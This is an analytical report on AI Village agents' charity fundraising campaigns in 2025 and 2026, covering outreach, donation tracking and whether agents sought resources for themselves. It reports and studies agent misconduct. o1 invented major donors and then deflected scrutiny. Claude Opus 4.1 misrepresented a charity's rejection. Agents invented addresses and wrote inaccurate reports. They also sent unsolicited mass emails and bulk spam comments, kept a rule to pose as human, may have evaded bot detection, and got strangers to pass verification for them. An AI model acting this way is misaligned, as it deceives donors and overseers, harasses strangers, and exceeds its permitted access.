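Moltbook is a social network exclusively for AI agents, where people may only watch, though some seemed to be posing as AI to get in, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Gemini 3.1 Pro still needed a person to verify its account there. Someone with the GitHub user name AliKelDev did so through a post on Twitter, and later gave money to the campaign. AI Digest does not say how the two came into contact. Nothing suggests that AliKelDev belonged to the operators' team, so Gemini seems to have passed verification with a stranger's help.

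Outside help had worked once before, during the previous goal. The agents wanted to send a US standards agency their comment on a proposed framework for AI identity, but email filters and website errors blocked them. An outside Claude agent and its human companion helped them submit it. In both cases, somebody who could pass a check did so for the agents. This may be a more realistic way around such barriers than having the agents solve a CAPTCHA themselves.

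#### The operators' own barrier

By April 2026 the agents could reach many more people than their predecessors, and some of those people did not want to hear from them. Between the campaigns, an agent in the Village had sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited email thanking him for his contributions to computing. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Pike was furious. The agent had used the kind of access that the operators give every agent.

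About a week into the 2026 campaign, Binksmith told the agents not to contact people who had not asked for it, including by posting on websites that had shown no interest in hearing from them. gemini-3-1-pro wrote that it had cancelled its plans for IndieHackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, and that Hacker News and the Effective Altruism Forum were now off limits. The agents turned to platforms that welcomed AI and places where they already had a presence. This made the accounts they had opened before the rule more valuable than any they might open afterwards.

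On 14 April the operators introduced a tool for requesting exceptions. A bug lost that day's requests, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. In its later update, gemini-3-1-pro wrote that several requests were still unanswered, and listed Reddit, GitHub and the forum among the places where the agents needed approval. Websites did most of the blocking in 2025, but in 2026 the operators seem to have done at least as much, which makes it harder to tell how many more accounts the agents would have opened if left alone.

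### What became of the accounts

The 2025 agents had almost no access to social media by the end of their campaign. On the last day, two Twitter accounts were "suspended or inaccessible", according to AI Digest's summary of the goal. One was presumably Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The summary does not identify the other or specify which of them Twitter had suspended.

The agents' next long goal was to write a story and hold an event for 100 people. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* lists a session on 19 May 2025, ten days after the fundraiser closed, for posting an invitation on Twitter. The agents may have recovered an old Twitter account or opened a new one. By then o3 was managing the team's login details, and the agents were also setting up an Instagram account.

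GPT-4.1's memory from that week also contains an instruction to use a human persona and never mention AI in public content. During the fundraiser, the agents had presented themselves as AI, and their being AI was much of the appeal. No reason for the rule is recorded in the memory. The rule may have been meant to protect the accounts from another suspension, but it appears among notes on the event's colours and hashtags, so it may equally have been a choice of style. Either way, it would have made it harder for sites and readers to recognise the accounts as automated.

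In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its own password while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended its account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in the Village until February 2026. AI Digest describes the guides, templates and farewell letter Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before retiring, but doesn't mention it handing over its Twitter account. GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers during the second campaign, so it cannot have taken over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's following.

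In April 2026 GPT-5.4 went through dozens of pages on the agents' website, changing "are raising money" to "raised money" and marking the campaign as archived. AI Digest's summary does not mention any agent closing an account, which is unsurprising because the agents had opened many of them for an earlier goal and might need them for a later one.

From July 2026 the operators gave each agent its own goal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was to gain Twitter followers. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that it reached about 145 before Twitter suspended the account. On 12 October its goal changed to gaining followers on another site, delve.town. But on 3 November Tekofsky told it to stop writing repetitive messages on Twitter, so it seems to have had a working account again, either because Twitter had lifted the suspension or because Gemini was using a different account.

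After Tekofsky's message, Gemini wrote in its memory that "all GUI evasion protocols" were suspended. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the buttons and windows on a screen. The phrase could refer to ways of getting past Twitter's bot detection, which would be a marked change from how the agents had dealt with Reddit in 2025. Or it could mean workarounds for buttons that Gemini had trouble clicking. Gemini had already turned a plain list of threads to avoid into a warning about "context collapse", so this wording may also be exaggerated, and only the transcript of its Twitter sessions could show what Gemini meant.

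## Asking people and other agents for donations

In 2025 the agents found donors on Twitter and in their own group chat, where viewers could talk to them. In 2026 they had much more to show people, including a large website, videos and games. But they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, few of which could have had money to give.

### Twitter, a press release and the public chat

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the asking in 2025. According to Tekofsky, it tweeted regularly, held a question-and-answer session, sent a press release and posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. She calls it the best performer of the campaign. She doesn't mention any news coverage from the press release.

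Its "Mosquito Executives" tweets got the agents' best engagement, according to AI Digest. In the series, the bosses of a fictional mosquito company panic about donations for malaria prevention. In a post from Day 35, the chief executive tells staff that the second-quarter projections are "DISASTROUS". The Malaria Consortium page had already received roughly $255 by 23 April, nearly two weeks before that post, and its final total was $503. Even if the series prompted every later gift, it raised about $250.

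The forum appeal seems to have raised nothing. The agents posted it on 9 May, the last day, when they had reached 28% of their $7,000 goal. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* gives the running total as $1,984, which was also the final total. One reader replied with a link to a press report about JustGiving's charges and suggested not donating through the site.

The public chat probably brought in more donations than all of this, since Tekofsky notes that viewers were the main source of donations. Viewers who had spent an afternoon joking with an agent or helping it fill in a form had more reason to give than strangers on Twitter did.

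The chat also took up a lot of the agents' time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a viewer an Arkanoid game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave maths lessons in Spanish. Tekofsky treats these as distractions, and they do look like distractions from the assigned goal. But if the viewers were also the donors, entertaining them may have been some of the most useful fundraising the agents did. This is speculative, since nobody has matched donations to conversations.

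The agents had little success contacting people who had already donated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to send thank-you emails because they tend to lead to further gifts. It wrote the email but made up the recipient's address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not make the address work.

### Why most of the platform plan failed

The agents tried to divide social media sites among themselves, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet built an audience, on Twitter. o1 took Reddit, but lost its account before it could post an appeal. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, for reasons the operators could not work out. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, kept running but wrote inaccurate reports about the other agents' work and many documents that nobody used. The operators eventually prompted it to pause too.

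Two of the newer agents supported the others. o3 made images in Canva, a design tool, and in ChatGPT. Getting the images to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harder than making them, because the agents' Google Drive links kept giving their teammates a "Page Not Found" error. Gemini 2.5 Pro got around this by uploading a banner to LimeWire, a file-sharing service.

Bot detection explains o1's failure, but not the other agents' failures. Three of the four original agents were gone by late April, and building an audience takes longer than two or three weeks. The agents also tended to plan rather than ask for donations. They produced so many progress trackers and reports that the operators had to urge them to do something else. They might have spent much of April this way even with working accounts on every site.

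### The unsolicited emails of late 2025

The agents became much better at sending email between the two campaigns. They sent their first large mailing while working on a goal to reduce global poverty, after Reddit blocked them from posting. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the team to email charities instead, and within a day they had written to more than 50 organisations about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). When almost nobody answered, they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

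The next month they promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two mailings, and that most contained errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

That protection disappeared in December, when the operators set the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The agents sent hundreds of emails of appreciation to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). This time some of the addresses were real. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's public logs to reconstruct how one email reached Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go:

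1. Claude Opus 4.5 looked up one of Pike's code contributions on GitHub and added ".patch" to the web address, which displays the author's email address.
2. It typed the address into Gmail, and its session ended.
3. It typed the subject line in a second session and six paragraphs of thanks in a third.
4. In a fourth session it clicked "Send" and checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59.

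The log entries for all this span six minutes. The agent recorded the email as its third act of kindness that day, after messages to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created well-known programming languages. In the entries that Willison reproduces, the agent never considers whether Pike would want the email. Pike's angry reply spread widely, and van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, complained too.

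Willison's main objection was that the operators let agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first, not that the agents made mistakes. Binksmith replied that the operators had changed the prompt for that day's run to tell the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that the operators should probably have done so during the poverty goal.

Disabling the agents' Gmail accounts would have made unsolicited email harder to send, but it would not have removed the need for an instruction. Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak safeguard when the operators could have switched off the accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free email account elsewhere.

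### How outreach approval works

The December instruction covered email, and Binksmith's April 2026 rule also covered websites. In the approval tool that followed, an agent submits the recipient and the text it wants to send, and the operators approve or refuse. If they refuse, the agent gets a prompt not to go ahead. The tool does not lock the agent's browser or email, so compliance still depends on the agent.

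According to Binksmith, the operators approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They adopted this test because the agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or did not consider this at all. Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

This test is hard for a fundraiser to pass because a donation mainly benefits a patient somewhere else, while the person who receives the appeal loses whatever they give. A game or a useful guide with a donation link is more likely to pass than a plain request for money. The exemptions also gave the agents a reason to spend their time on other AIs, since they could write to agents whenever and as much as they wanted but had to wait for permission to approach people, a process AI Digest calls slow.

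### The website, the videos and the Dev.to posts

The 2026 agents had few of their predecessors' problems with forms and files. Besides the 29-page website and the YouTube videos, they made a quiz about the Village, guides to employer matching (where a company adds to its staff's donations) and a page of free tools for programmers. They also wrote a poem together and set it to unlock when total donations reached $500.

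The agents recognised that their main problem was trust, not building things. On the programmers' site Dev.to, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) called trust the biggest hurdle for an AI fundraiser. The agents responded by publishing verification logs and a file of campaign data that other programs could read. This might reassure a programmer who wanted to check the numbers, but most people deciding whether to give $20 do not open a data file. Potential donors would also have to find the campaign first, and GPT-5.4's tiny Twitter following did little to help them find it.

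Most of the Dev.to posts reported a new total and asked for one more donor. The 8 April post asked someone to be "Donor #6". Two days later, with $235 raised, another asked for the last $15 needed to reach $250. The amounts were small partly because the agents believed the 2025 campaign had raised only $232, a figure they had seen on one of its pages. The agent gemini-3-1-pro celebrated passing that figure under the headline *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* On 14 April, Binksmith told them the real figure was about $2,000.

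The table shows the total at points during the campaign. The first two rows come from forum updates by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), the next three from Dev.to and the last from AI Digest.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Donors | Average of the gifts since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | $33 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | $50 |
| 8 April | $205 | 5 | $45 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | $30 |
| Mid-April | $320 | 12 | $14 |
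| 24 April | $510 | 17 | $38 |

Learning the true target made little difference to how fast the agents raised money. They had about $300 on 14 April and raised about $210 more in the remaining nine weekdays, roughly as long as the first $300 had taken.

The Effective Altruism Forum was less welcoming than Dev.to. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted its introduction, a reader referred the agents to the forum's rules, saying that promotional comments might count as spam and that the agents had not shown how MSF related to effective altruism. The two 2025 charities would have been easier to defend there, since GiveWell recommends both.

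### Appeals to other agents

According to Tekofsky, the agents aimed most of their 2026 promotion at other AIs, carrying on from their previous goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to tailor its appeals to the anonymous board 4claw, asking users to put a human life "ahead of the pronoun debate".

An appeal to an agent raises money only if the agent reads it and mentions it to its owner, and the owner decides to give. Minuteandone, the supporter who had told GPT-5.4 about YouTube, suggested making the request explicit, and gemini-3-1-pro adopted the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF." The advice was sensible, but it only works on platforms where agents have attentive owners.

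ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, shows how far the agents took this approach. When Tekofsky looked, the site had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all but 190 of the comments, an average of about 56 per post.

Opus almost certainly used a script to post these comments in bulk, because it could not have written them one at a time by clicking and typing. On 23 March, the operators told the agents to meet outside agents. Tekofsky published the figures on 27 May, according to the archive of the project's newsletter, AI Village (2026). Even if Opus had done nothing but post comments during the Village's four hours each weekday between those dates, it would have had to post about 16 a minute.

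The volume of comments could not make up for the small audience. Even if all 37 writers had owners who read every comment, Opus would have reached only a few dozen people. One of the 17 donors, AliKelDev, had verified Gemini 3.1 Pro's account on Moltbook, an agent platform. But AliKelDev had therefore already dealt with one of the agents, and AI Digest does not attribute the gift to an appeal there.

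Some of what the agents published on these sites was hardly fundraising. Claude Opus 4.7, which joined in the last days, wrote a series of 33 posts about verification, the continuity of its identity and its own errors. In one ClawPrint headline, it announced its third retraction in four days.

### The return to human readers

AI Digest credits the agents with moving from "agent-platform spam" to addressing human readers after people criticised them. On 15 April Tekofsky told them to be creative and do more than post links. Minuteandone suggested a game, and the agents made a trivia quiz about MSF and a memory game about medical supplies. They also set up a live page where donors could ask questions.

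Minuteandone tested what the agents made and told them about problems, such as cut-off links under the videos. Minuteandone also complained that the website's tool for generating thank-you letters felt "kinda like your lying", because the letters were impersonal and the agents had not written them. The agents fixed such problems within minutes, according to AI Digest. Viewers in the chat had done the same kind of work during the 2025 campaign, but this time it depended largely on one person.

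The agents only partly changed their audience. Tekofsky says Kimi K2.6, which joined about a week after her message, spammed agent message boards like the rest of the group. AI Digest's account, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, is more favourable. The last five donors gave a total of $190, more than twice what the previous six gave, so the games and the question page may have helped. With so few gifts, one generous donor could also explain the difference.

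### What each campaign yielded

| | 2025 campaign | 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Hours run | 60 to 66 | 68 to 72 |
| Agents at a time | 4 | 4, then 6 for about three days |
| Raised per agent-hour | $7.52 to $8.27 | $1.77 to $1.88 |

The last row divides each total by the hours run and by four agents. For 2025, Tekofsky's figure of 60 hours gives 240 agent-hours and $8.27 per agent-hour, while the 66 hours on AI Digest's timeline give $7.52. Counting the two agents who joined the 2026 campaign late would lower its figure to about $1.68. The 2025 count of 26 supporters combines 17 on the Helen Keller International page and 9 on the Malaria Consortium page, so anyone who gave to both is counted twice.

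Neither campaign made sense as a way of raising money. The Village cost about $10,000 a month to run in June 2026. If it cost the same in April, and the operators spent equally on each of 15 agents, the four campaigners cost roughly $2,000 to run, about four times what they raised. The true cost was probably higher, since these were some of the most expensive models. The operators could have given the money to MSF themselves, but they were paying to see what the agents would do.

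The number of supporters fell by about a third between the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, and the average gift fell by about 60%. If the 17 supporters in 2026 had given as much on average as those in 2025, the second campaign would have raised about $1,300. If it had drawn 26 supporters, as in 2025, at the 2026 average, it would have raised $780. By either calculation, smaller gifts account for more than half of the $1,474 shortfall. However, a few large gifts can change the average a lot in campaigns this small, and one £100 donation made up about a quarter of the Malaria Consortium total.

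### Why the total fell

Tekofsky considers the smaller audience the main reason, but she also suggests that an AI-run fundraiser had become less of a novelty because many people were using agents at work by 2026. Her account easily explains why there were fewer donors. It can also explain the smaller gifts if we assume that people give more to agents they have spent time with.

The timing suggests that the outreach rule was not the main reason the 2026 agents raised money more slowly than the 2025 agents. They raised $205 in the first five or six weekdays, before or around the time Binksmith extended the rule to websites. That is at most $41 a day, well below the 2025 average of about $71 per weekday. New donors also kept arriving at about one a day after the rule changed. But the ban on unsolicited email had been in force since December, so the 2026 agents were somewhat more restricted than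 the 2025 agents from the start.

Several other things changed at the same time:

- The agents chose a famous medical charity over two that GiveWell recommends, and early followers of the Village may have cared about GiveWell's advice.
- They directed most of their promotion at AIs.
- They spent nearly two weeks aiming at a record of $232.
- No Sonnet model ran the Twitter account, which passed to GPT-5.4.
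- The Village had a worse reputation after the emails to programmers. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, mocked the $1,984 as a modest return on the cost of the models.

The two totals don't show how much each of these causes mattered, because each campaign happened only once and all of these factors differed between the two. Tekofsky similarly compares the Village to anthropology, saying it cannot isolate differences as a laboratory experiment could. Reopening the chat for a third campaign would test her main explanation, and asking donors how they had heard of the appeal would help more, but neither would recreate the novelty of the first AI-run fundraiser.

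## Recording donations and answering offers of money

The public donation pages displayed running totals of the money raised, and the agents also kept their own records. In 2025 they spent many hours on these records, which most of the team could not open. By 2026 their totals were reliable, but for much of the campaign the agents compared them with the wrong figure for the previous year.

### Spreadsheets that teammates could not open

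Several agents counted the same donations in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a donor-tracking document by Day 8, and GPT-4o checked the totals on JustGiving. AI Digest reports that o3 set up a tracker spreadsheet after it joined in mid-April. GPT-4.1 copied donors' comments into spreadsheets. Tekofsky mentions this duplication as one of the problems in the agents' teamwork.

Because the agents had trouble with Google Drive, o3's tracker was of little use to the others. On the last day only o3 could see its spreadsheets, so the team posted updates in the chat and o3 copied them in by hand. AI Digest reports that GPT-4.1 tried one broken link about 40 times over several days and logged each failure.

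The problem continued after the campaign ended. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* describes how, on Day 39, three agents spent nearly an hour trying to open a published copy of the sheet and reporting the same "404" (file not found) error. They got access after o3 added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to the tracker as editors, one at a time. The team confirmed a total of $1,984, which the agents could have read off the two JustGiving pages at any point.

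Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept a ledger in its memory, but the figures were inconsistent. On 23 April the agent recorded $1,451 for Helen Keller International and $253.17 for Malaria Consortium, which add up to $1,704.17, but it recorded a combined total of $1,678. It also recorded three supporters for Malaria Consortium in one place and four in another. A £20 gift in the ledger, worth about the missing $26.17, would explain both errors. The agent probably added this gift to Malaria Consortium's total but not to the combined total or one of the supporter counts.

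Judging by the names in the ledger, two of the first four donors to Malaria Consortium were probably viewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded the anonymous £20 gift under the name ImaginativeLocust and a €50 gift under HorribleSwan, and viewers in the Village chat had similar names, such as PracticalSlug and GrandPorpoise. This fits Tekofsky's view that the audience supplied most of the money.

### Totals read from the platforms in 2026

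The 2026 agents took their totals from the platforms' APIs, which are web addresses where programs can fetch data. They no longer had to copy numbers from screenshots or remember them between sessions. Their campaign website added the Every.org and DonorDrive figures together. When AI Village announced $205 on Day 373, the post linked to both APIs so that readers could check the sum.

However, the agents misjudged what made these figures trustworthy. A commenter, traverse, had suggested that people trust a claim more when they see it independently in several places, so the agents published the same data file through GitHub, Dev.to, The Colony, ClawPrint and Twitter. But all five copies came from the agents, so they were no more reliable than one, and the independent evidence for the figures was the platforms' own data.

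The Every.org page also shows the names and messages of some donors. On *AI Village Turns 1*, one gift is from "Opus 46 and principal Evan", an outside agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the person it works for. In their message, they thank the Village for conversations about identity during the agents' previous goal. So the agents' contact with other AIs seems to have led to at least one donation, though the page does not show the amount.

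### Checking the final figures

The reported totals are close to the platforms' own records for both years.

| Campaign | Reported total | Platform's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International, 2025 | $1,481 | $1,481.00 | None |
| Malaria Consortium, 2025 | $503 | $502.26 | $0.74 |
| Doctors Without Borders, 2026 | $510 from 17 donors | $505 from 16 supporters (Every.org) | $5 and one donor |

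The 74 cents may come from rounding up, or JustGiving may have later converted the gifts in pounds and euros at a slightly different rate. JustGiving lists the whole amount as online donations and none as offline donations, which are those collected outside the site. The same is true of the Helen Keller International page, so the agents did not increase either total by entering gifts made outside the site.

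The 2026 difference is probably due to one person giving $5 through DonorDrive. The agents' website counted both platforms, so one such gift would account for both the missing money and the missing donor. DonorDrive still showed nothing on Day 373, so the gift would have come in the last two weeks. Every.org may instead have cancelled or refunded a $5 donation after the agents had counted it. Neither AI Digest nor Tekofsky explains the difference.

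### The $232 error

The agents were much less careful with the previous year's total. They took it to be $232, less than an eighth of the true figure. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro asked in *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* for the last $27 needed to match the $232.

The $232 figure came from "Sonnet's page", according to a chat message that AI Digest reproduces. If this was a donation page, the agents did not see its final total, because the two 2025 pages finished at $1,481 and about $502. The Helen Keller International page passed $232 within about a week of its launch, when Binksmith reported a total of $300. The agents may have found an old copy of that page or an old note of its total.

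They could easily have checked, because the 2025 agents had published the full total in their last forum appeal and Tekofsky had included it in the operators' recap. The agents also had a tool for searching the Village's history.

After Binksmith corrected the agents on 14 April, one of them, probably Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed the news to its three teammates as a "HUGE UPDATE". gemini-3-1-pro then rewrote an earlier Dev.to post as *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* In it, the agent admitted a "major misconception", gave the correct amount for each charity, and conceded that the $280 milestone it had previously celebrated was far short of the record.

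The agents corrected the error publicly and in detail, even though this made their results look worse. But Binksmith had told them about it in a public chat, so people would have noticed if they had kept the old figure. Some donors may have given on 10 April because they thought the record was within reach. Their money still went to MSF, but the agents had given them a false reason to hurry.

### Offers made to the agents

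Two people are known to have offered the 2025 agents money, both for the charities. One was ConvincingLark, probably another viewer. According to o1's memory from mid-April, which AI Digest reproduces, ConvincingLark proposed a 200% match of up to $60, adding two dollars for every dollar others gave. If the $60 limit applied to ConvincingLark's own contribution, the first $30 from other donors would have used up the offer. If it applied to the donations being matched, ConvincingLark could have owed up to $120.

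o1 recorded the match as a possibility, and AI Digest does not report what any agent replied or whether ConvincingLark paid. ConvincingLark's name is not among the four Malaria Consortium donors in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ledger. The ledger has only a total for Helen Keller International, so a gift could have gone there without leaving a separate entry. Even $120 would have been only 6% of what the campaign raised.

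The other offer came from Number72, who proposed giving the Malaria Consortium campaign one SOL, the currency of the Solana cryptocurrency payment network. One SOL was worth roughly $150 to $175 at the time, enough to increase the campaign's total by about a third. On the last day, with less than three hours to go, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the team that it had emailed Number72 about the offer and was writing another email, to someone called @parafactual. AI Digest does not describe either email's contents, so it is unclear whether @parafactual had offered anything.

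Number72 probably did not give through the JustGiving page. The combined total was $1,984 in the forum appeal that day and had not changed by Day 39, and no new donations had arrived since 9 May. Number72 might have given another way, because *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* told donors that they could give cryptocurrency through The Giving Block, a service that processes such gifts for charities. Or Number72 may never have received the email, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had emailed an invented address before, and AI Digest does not mention where Claude got this one.

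In 2026 gemini-3-1-pro offered code reviews and custom scripts to people who gave to MSF (*New YouTube Video*). By then the campaign had $350 from 14 donors, so the last three donors gave $160 between them. AI Digest does not connect any of these gifts to the offer. Programmers sell code reviews, so this was close to working for pay, but the agent asked customers to pay the charity. There is no report of anyone offering money to a 2026 agent for its own use.

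### Whether any agent had a wallet

There is no sign that any agent in either campaign had a working cryptocurrency wallet. Binksmith's list of what each agent receives includes no wallet or bank account, so the operators do not seem to have supplied one. In his April 2025 launch post, he mentioned giving agents access to money only as something to try later, perhaps as a reward for completing tasks set by viewers.

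GPT-4o came closest by installing the wallet software MetaMask, but AI Digest does not report that it finished the setup. The operators replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, more than three weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to Number72. Even if GPT-4o had finished, its successor would have needed the secret key to use the wallet.

GPT-4o was trying to set up the wallet to take donations, which was within the goal. But the wallet was riskier than The Giving Block, because an agent would have held the money. AI Digest does not mention GPT-4o considering this difference.

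### False statements about donors

The agents also said several false things to or about donors. It helps to judge each one as an error, an invention or a deception. An agent makes an error when it misreads real information or fails to update it. It invents something when it has no source and makes up a plausible detail. It deceives when it has reason to know that a statement is false but makes it anyway, intending it to be believed.

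In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky looked for deception in the Village's records. By November 2025 the operators had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They had found many falsehoods that helped an agent towards its goal and that the agent should have been able to recognise, but no case where an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. Tekofsky takes her examples from later goals, but some involve Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which both worked on the first fundraiser.

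#### Mistakes in the appeals

The $232 figure was an error, and the last forum appeal of 2025 contains another. The agents wrote that $100 could protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency, although they had just given the cost as about $1 per child per year. At that price, $100 would cover about 100 children. They had probably divided by $1.50, the price they gave for one course of Malaria Consortium's medicine. The mistake made the donation sound less effective than their own figures implied, so it doesn't look like an attempt to mislead donors.

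#### o1's philanthropists

In the most serious case, o1 claimed to have major donors who did not exist. When Binksmith asked about the team's fundraising strategy, o1 said it had three philanthropists who had supported Helen Keller International before, and a family foundation interested in global health. When people in the chat were sceptical, o1 answered that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet," according to AI Digest.

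o1's first answer looks like invention. Language models often supply details that a question seems to call for, and major donors are a normal part of a fundraising strategy. The refusal is closer to deception, because it stopped anyone from checking the story. A human fundraiser who said the same thing would almost certainly be lying. But o1 may have been continuing in the role it had started, since charities do keep the names of large donors private. By then its earlier answer was also part of the text it was working from.

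Tekofsky describes a later case that makes this second explanation more plausible. The charity Heifer International had turned down a tool made by the agents. Claude Opus 4.1 had the rejection in its memory, along with a teammate's claim that Heifer's reply was "social proof" for the tool. Over dozens of emails, Opus came to tell other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it around the world. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie and suggests "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. This would not excuse what o1 told Binksmith, but it shows that an agent can keep repeating a falsehood while it has the correct information in its memory.

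o1 did not add imaginary donations to the accounts. Its mid-April memory has a total of $400, close to the $355 in GPT-4o's memory from about the same time.

#### The thank-you messages

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made up the address for its thank-you email. Tekofsky treats this as a lack of situational awareness, because the agent never considered whether it could contact the donors at all. The agents had made a similar mistake when they planned rewards for donors. GPT-4o drafted a scheme that promised personalised emails once donations reached $1,000, and the team described it in a forum post. The campaign had passed $1,000 by 23 April, but AI Digest does not report that any donor received such an email.

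The thank-you generator that Minuteandone complained about in 2026 could mislead people even if no agent intended it to. An automatic letter that appears to be a personal message from an agent gives a false impression, unlike the automatic receipts many charities send, which few donors would call dishonest. AI Digest does not describe what the agents changed in the generator after the complaint.

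#### o3's placeholders

According to Tekofsky's study, when o3 lacked a piece of information, it often made up a placeholder, such as a user name and password. After its memory had been shortened a few times, it could treat the placeholder as real. Because o3 set up the 2025 donation tracker, the tracker alone would be weak evidence of the total, but JustGiving's record supports it.

### Why a false report is not evidence of taking money

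The agents wrote the reports, but the platforms held the donations and paid the charities. Organisers could not withdraw any of the money. If o1 had falsely told Binksmith that its philanthropists had given large sums, the JustGiving pages would still have shown about $400.

Most of the false statements would also not help hide a theft. Someone who steals donations usually needs the accounts to show less than donors gave. But o1 claimed supporters who had given nothing, and where the reported totals differ from the platforms' records, they are slightly higher. The $232 figure understated a total, but the charities' donation pages had recorded that money a year earlier.

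A false report would be much more worrying if it hid where a gift had gone. For example, an agent might confirm that a payment had arrived when it never appeared on a donation page, and the donor might have proof of paying. Neither AI Digest nor Tekofsky mentions such a complaint. Of the known offers, Number72's is the most worth checking, because cryptocurrency could have gone straight to a wallet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email would show whether the agent sent Number72 to a charity payment page or supplied a wallet address.

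## Whether any agent sought money, access or accounts for itself

An agent could have gained from the campaigns without taking any donations, by collecting accounts, followers or logins that the fundraiser did not need. No donor would have noticed. Several things the agents did look a little like this, but they are hard to judge by impression because the goal was to raise as much money as possible, and almost any account can help with that.

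### Five questions to ask of each act

1. Did the goal call for it? A fundraiser needs a donation page. It does not need a third Twitter account.
2. Who proposed it? An agent that follows a viewer's suggestion reveals less about its own tendencies than one that has the idea itself.
3. Who controlled what the agent gained? Agents cannot reach money in a charity's account, but they can spend money in their own wallet. If an attempt failed, the question is who would have had control if it had worked.
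4. Did the agent keep or use the gain after the goal ended?
5. Did the agent disclose it to its teammates, the operators or the public?

An act counts as resource acquisition beyond the task if the goal did not call for it, the agent chose it without prompting from a person, and the agent controlled, or would have controlled, the result. If a person proposed the act, it counts only if the agent then took the gain for its own use. An account that the goal did call for also counts if the agent tries to keep it afterwards for a purpose nobody assigned. Merely leaving the account open does not count as trying to keep it.

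An agent can seek resources for itself openly, but secrecy makes any of these cases more serious because it suggests that the agent expected the operators to object. Secrecy alone doesn't show that an agent sought resources for itself, since an agent may hide a mistake and gain nothing by it.

GPT-4o would clearly have been seeking money for itself if it had finished setting up its crypto wallet, sent a donor the wallet's address instead of the charity's, kept the secret key after the campaign, and left the payment out of its reports.

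Real cases are less clear, and how an agent later uses what it gained often matters most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gathered Twitter followers for the charity, but an agent that wanted an audience for itself would have posted much the same way. The difference would show only after the goal ended. By the last day of the 2025 campaign, the Twitter accounts were out of use, so nobody could observe what Claude would have done with its followers. In 2026 the operators soon set new goals, which gave the agents legitimate reasons to keep using their accounts.

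### The candidates

The table applies the five questions to the acts that look most like resource acquisition in the two campaigns. "Unknown" means that neither AI Digest nor Tekofsky reports the answer.

| Act | Did the goal call for it? | Who proposed it? | Who controlled the gain? | Kept or used afterwards? | Disclosed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 builds Reddit karma (2025) | Yes, so that it could post appeals | The agents | o1, until Reddit suspended it | No | Yes, it commented as o1 | Within the task |
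| Agents attempt an OnlyFans page (2025) | Doubtful | Viewers | Probably nobody | No sign of it | Unknown | Viewers' idea; no known gain |
| GPT-4o tries to set up a crypto wallet (2025) | Partly; other ways to take crypto existed | Unknown | GPT-4o, if it had worked | No sign of it | Yes, it announced success | Within the task, but needlessly risky |
| Number72 offers one SOL (2025) | Yes, if it went to the charity | Number72 | Unknown | Unknown | Partly; Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the team about its email | Open |
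| o1 tries to log in as "@monadguy" (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody; Twitter blocked it | No sign of it | Yes, it told the team | Open |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet gains Twitter followers (2025) | Yes | Unknown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Account out of use on the last day | Yes, publicly | Within the task |
| GPT-5.4 opens a YouTube channel (2026) | Yes | A supporter | GPT-5.4 | Possibly | Yes, publicly | Within the task |
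| Claude Opus 4.6 comments in bulk (2026) | Some of it | Probably Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Yes, publicly | Excessive, but probably not acquisition |
| Agents reuse accounts for later goals (both) | Yes, the later goals did | The operators set those goals | The agents, with operators able to close some | Yes | Yes | Within the later tasks |

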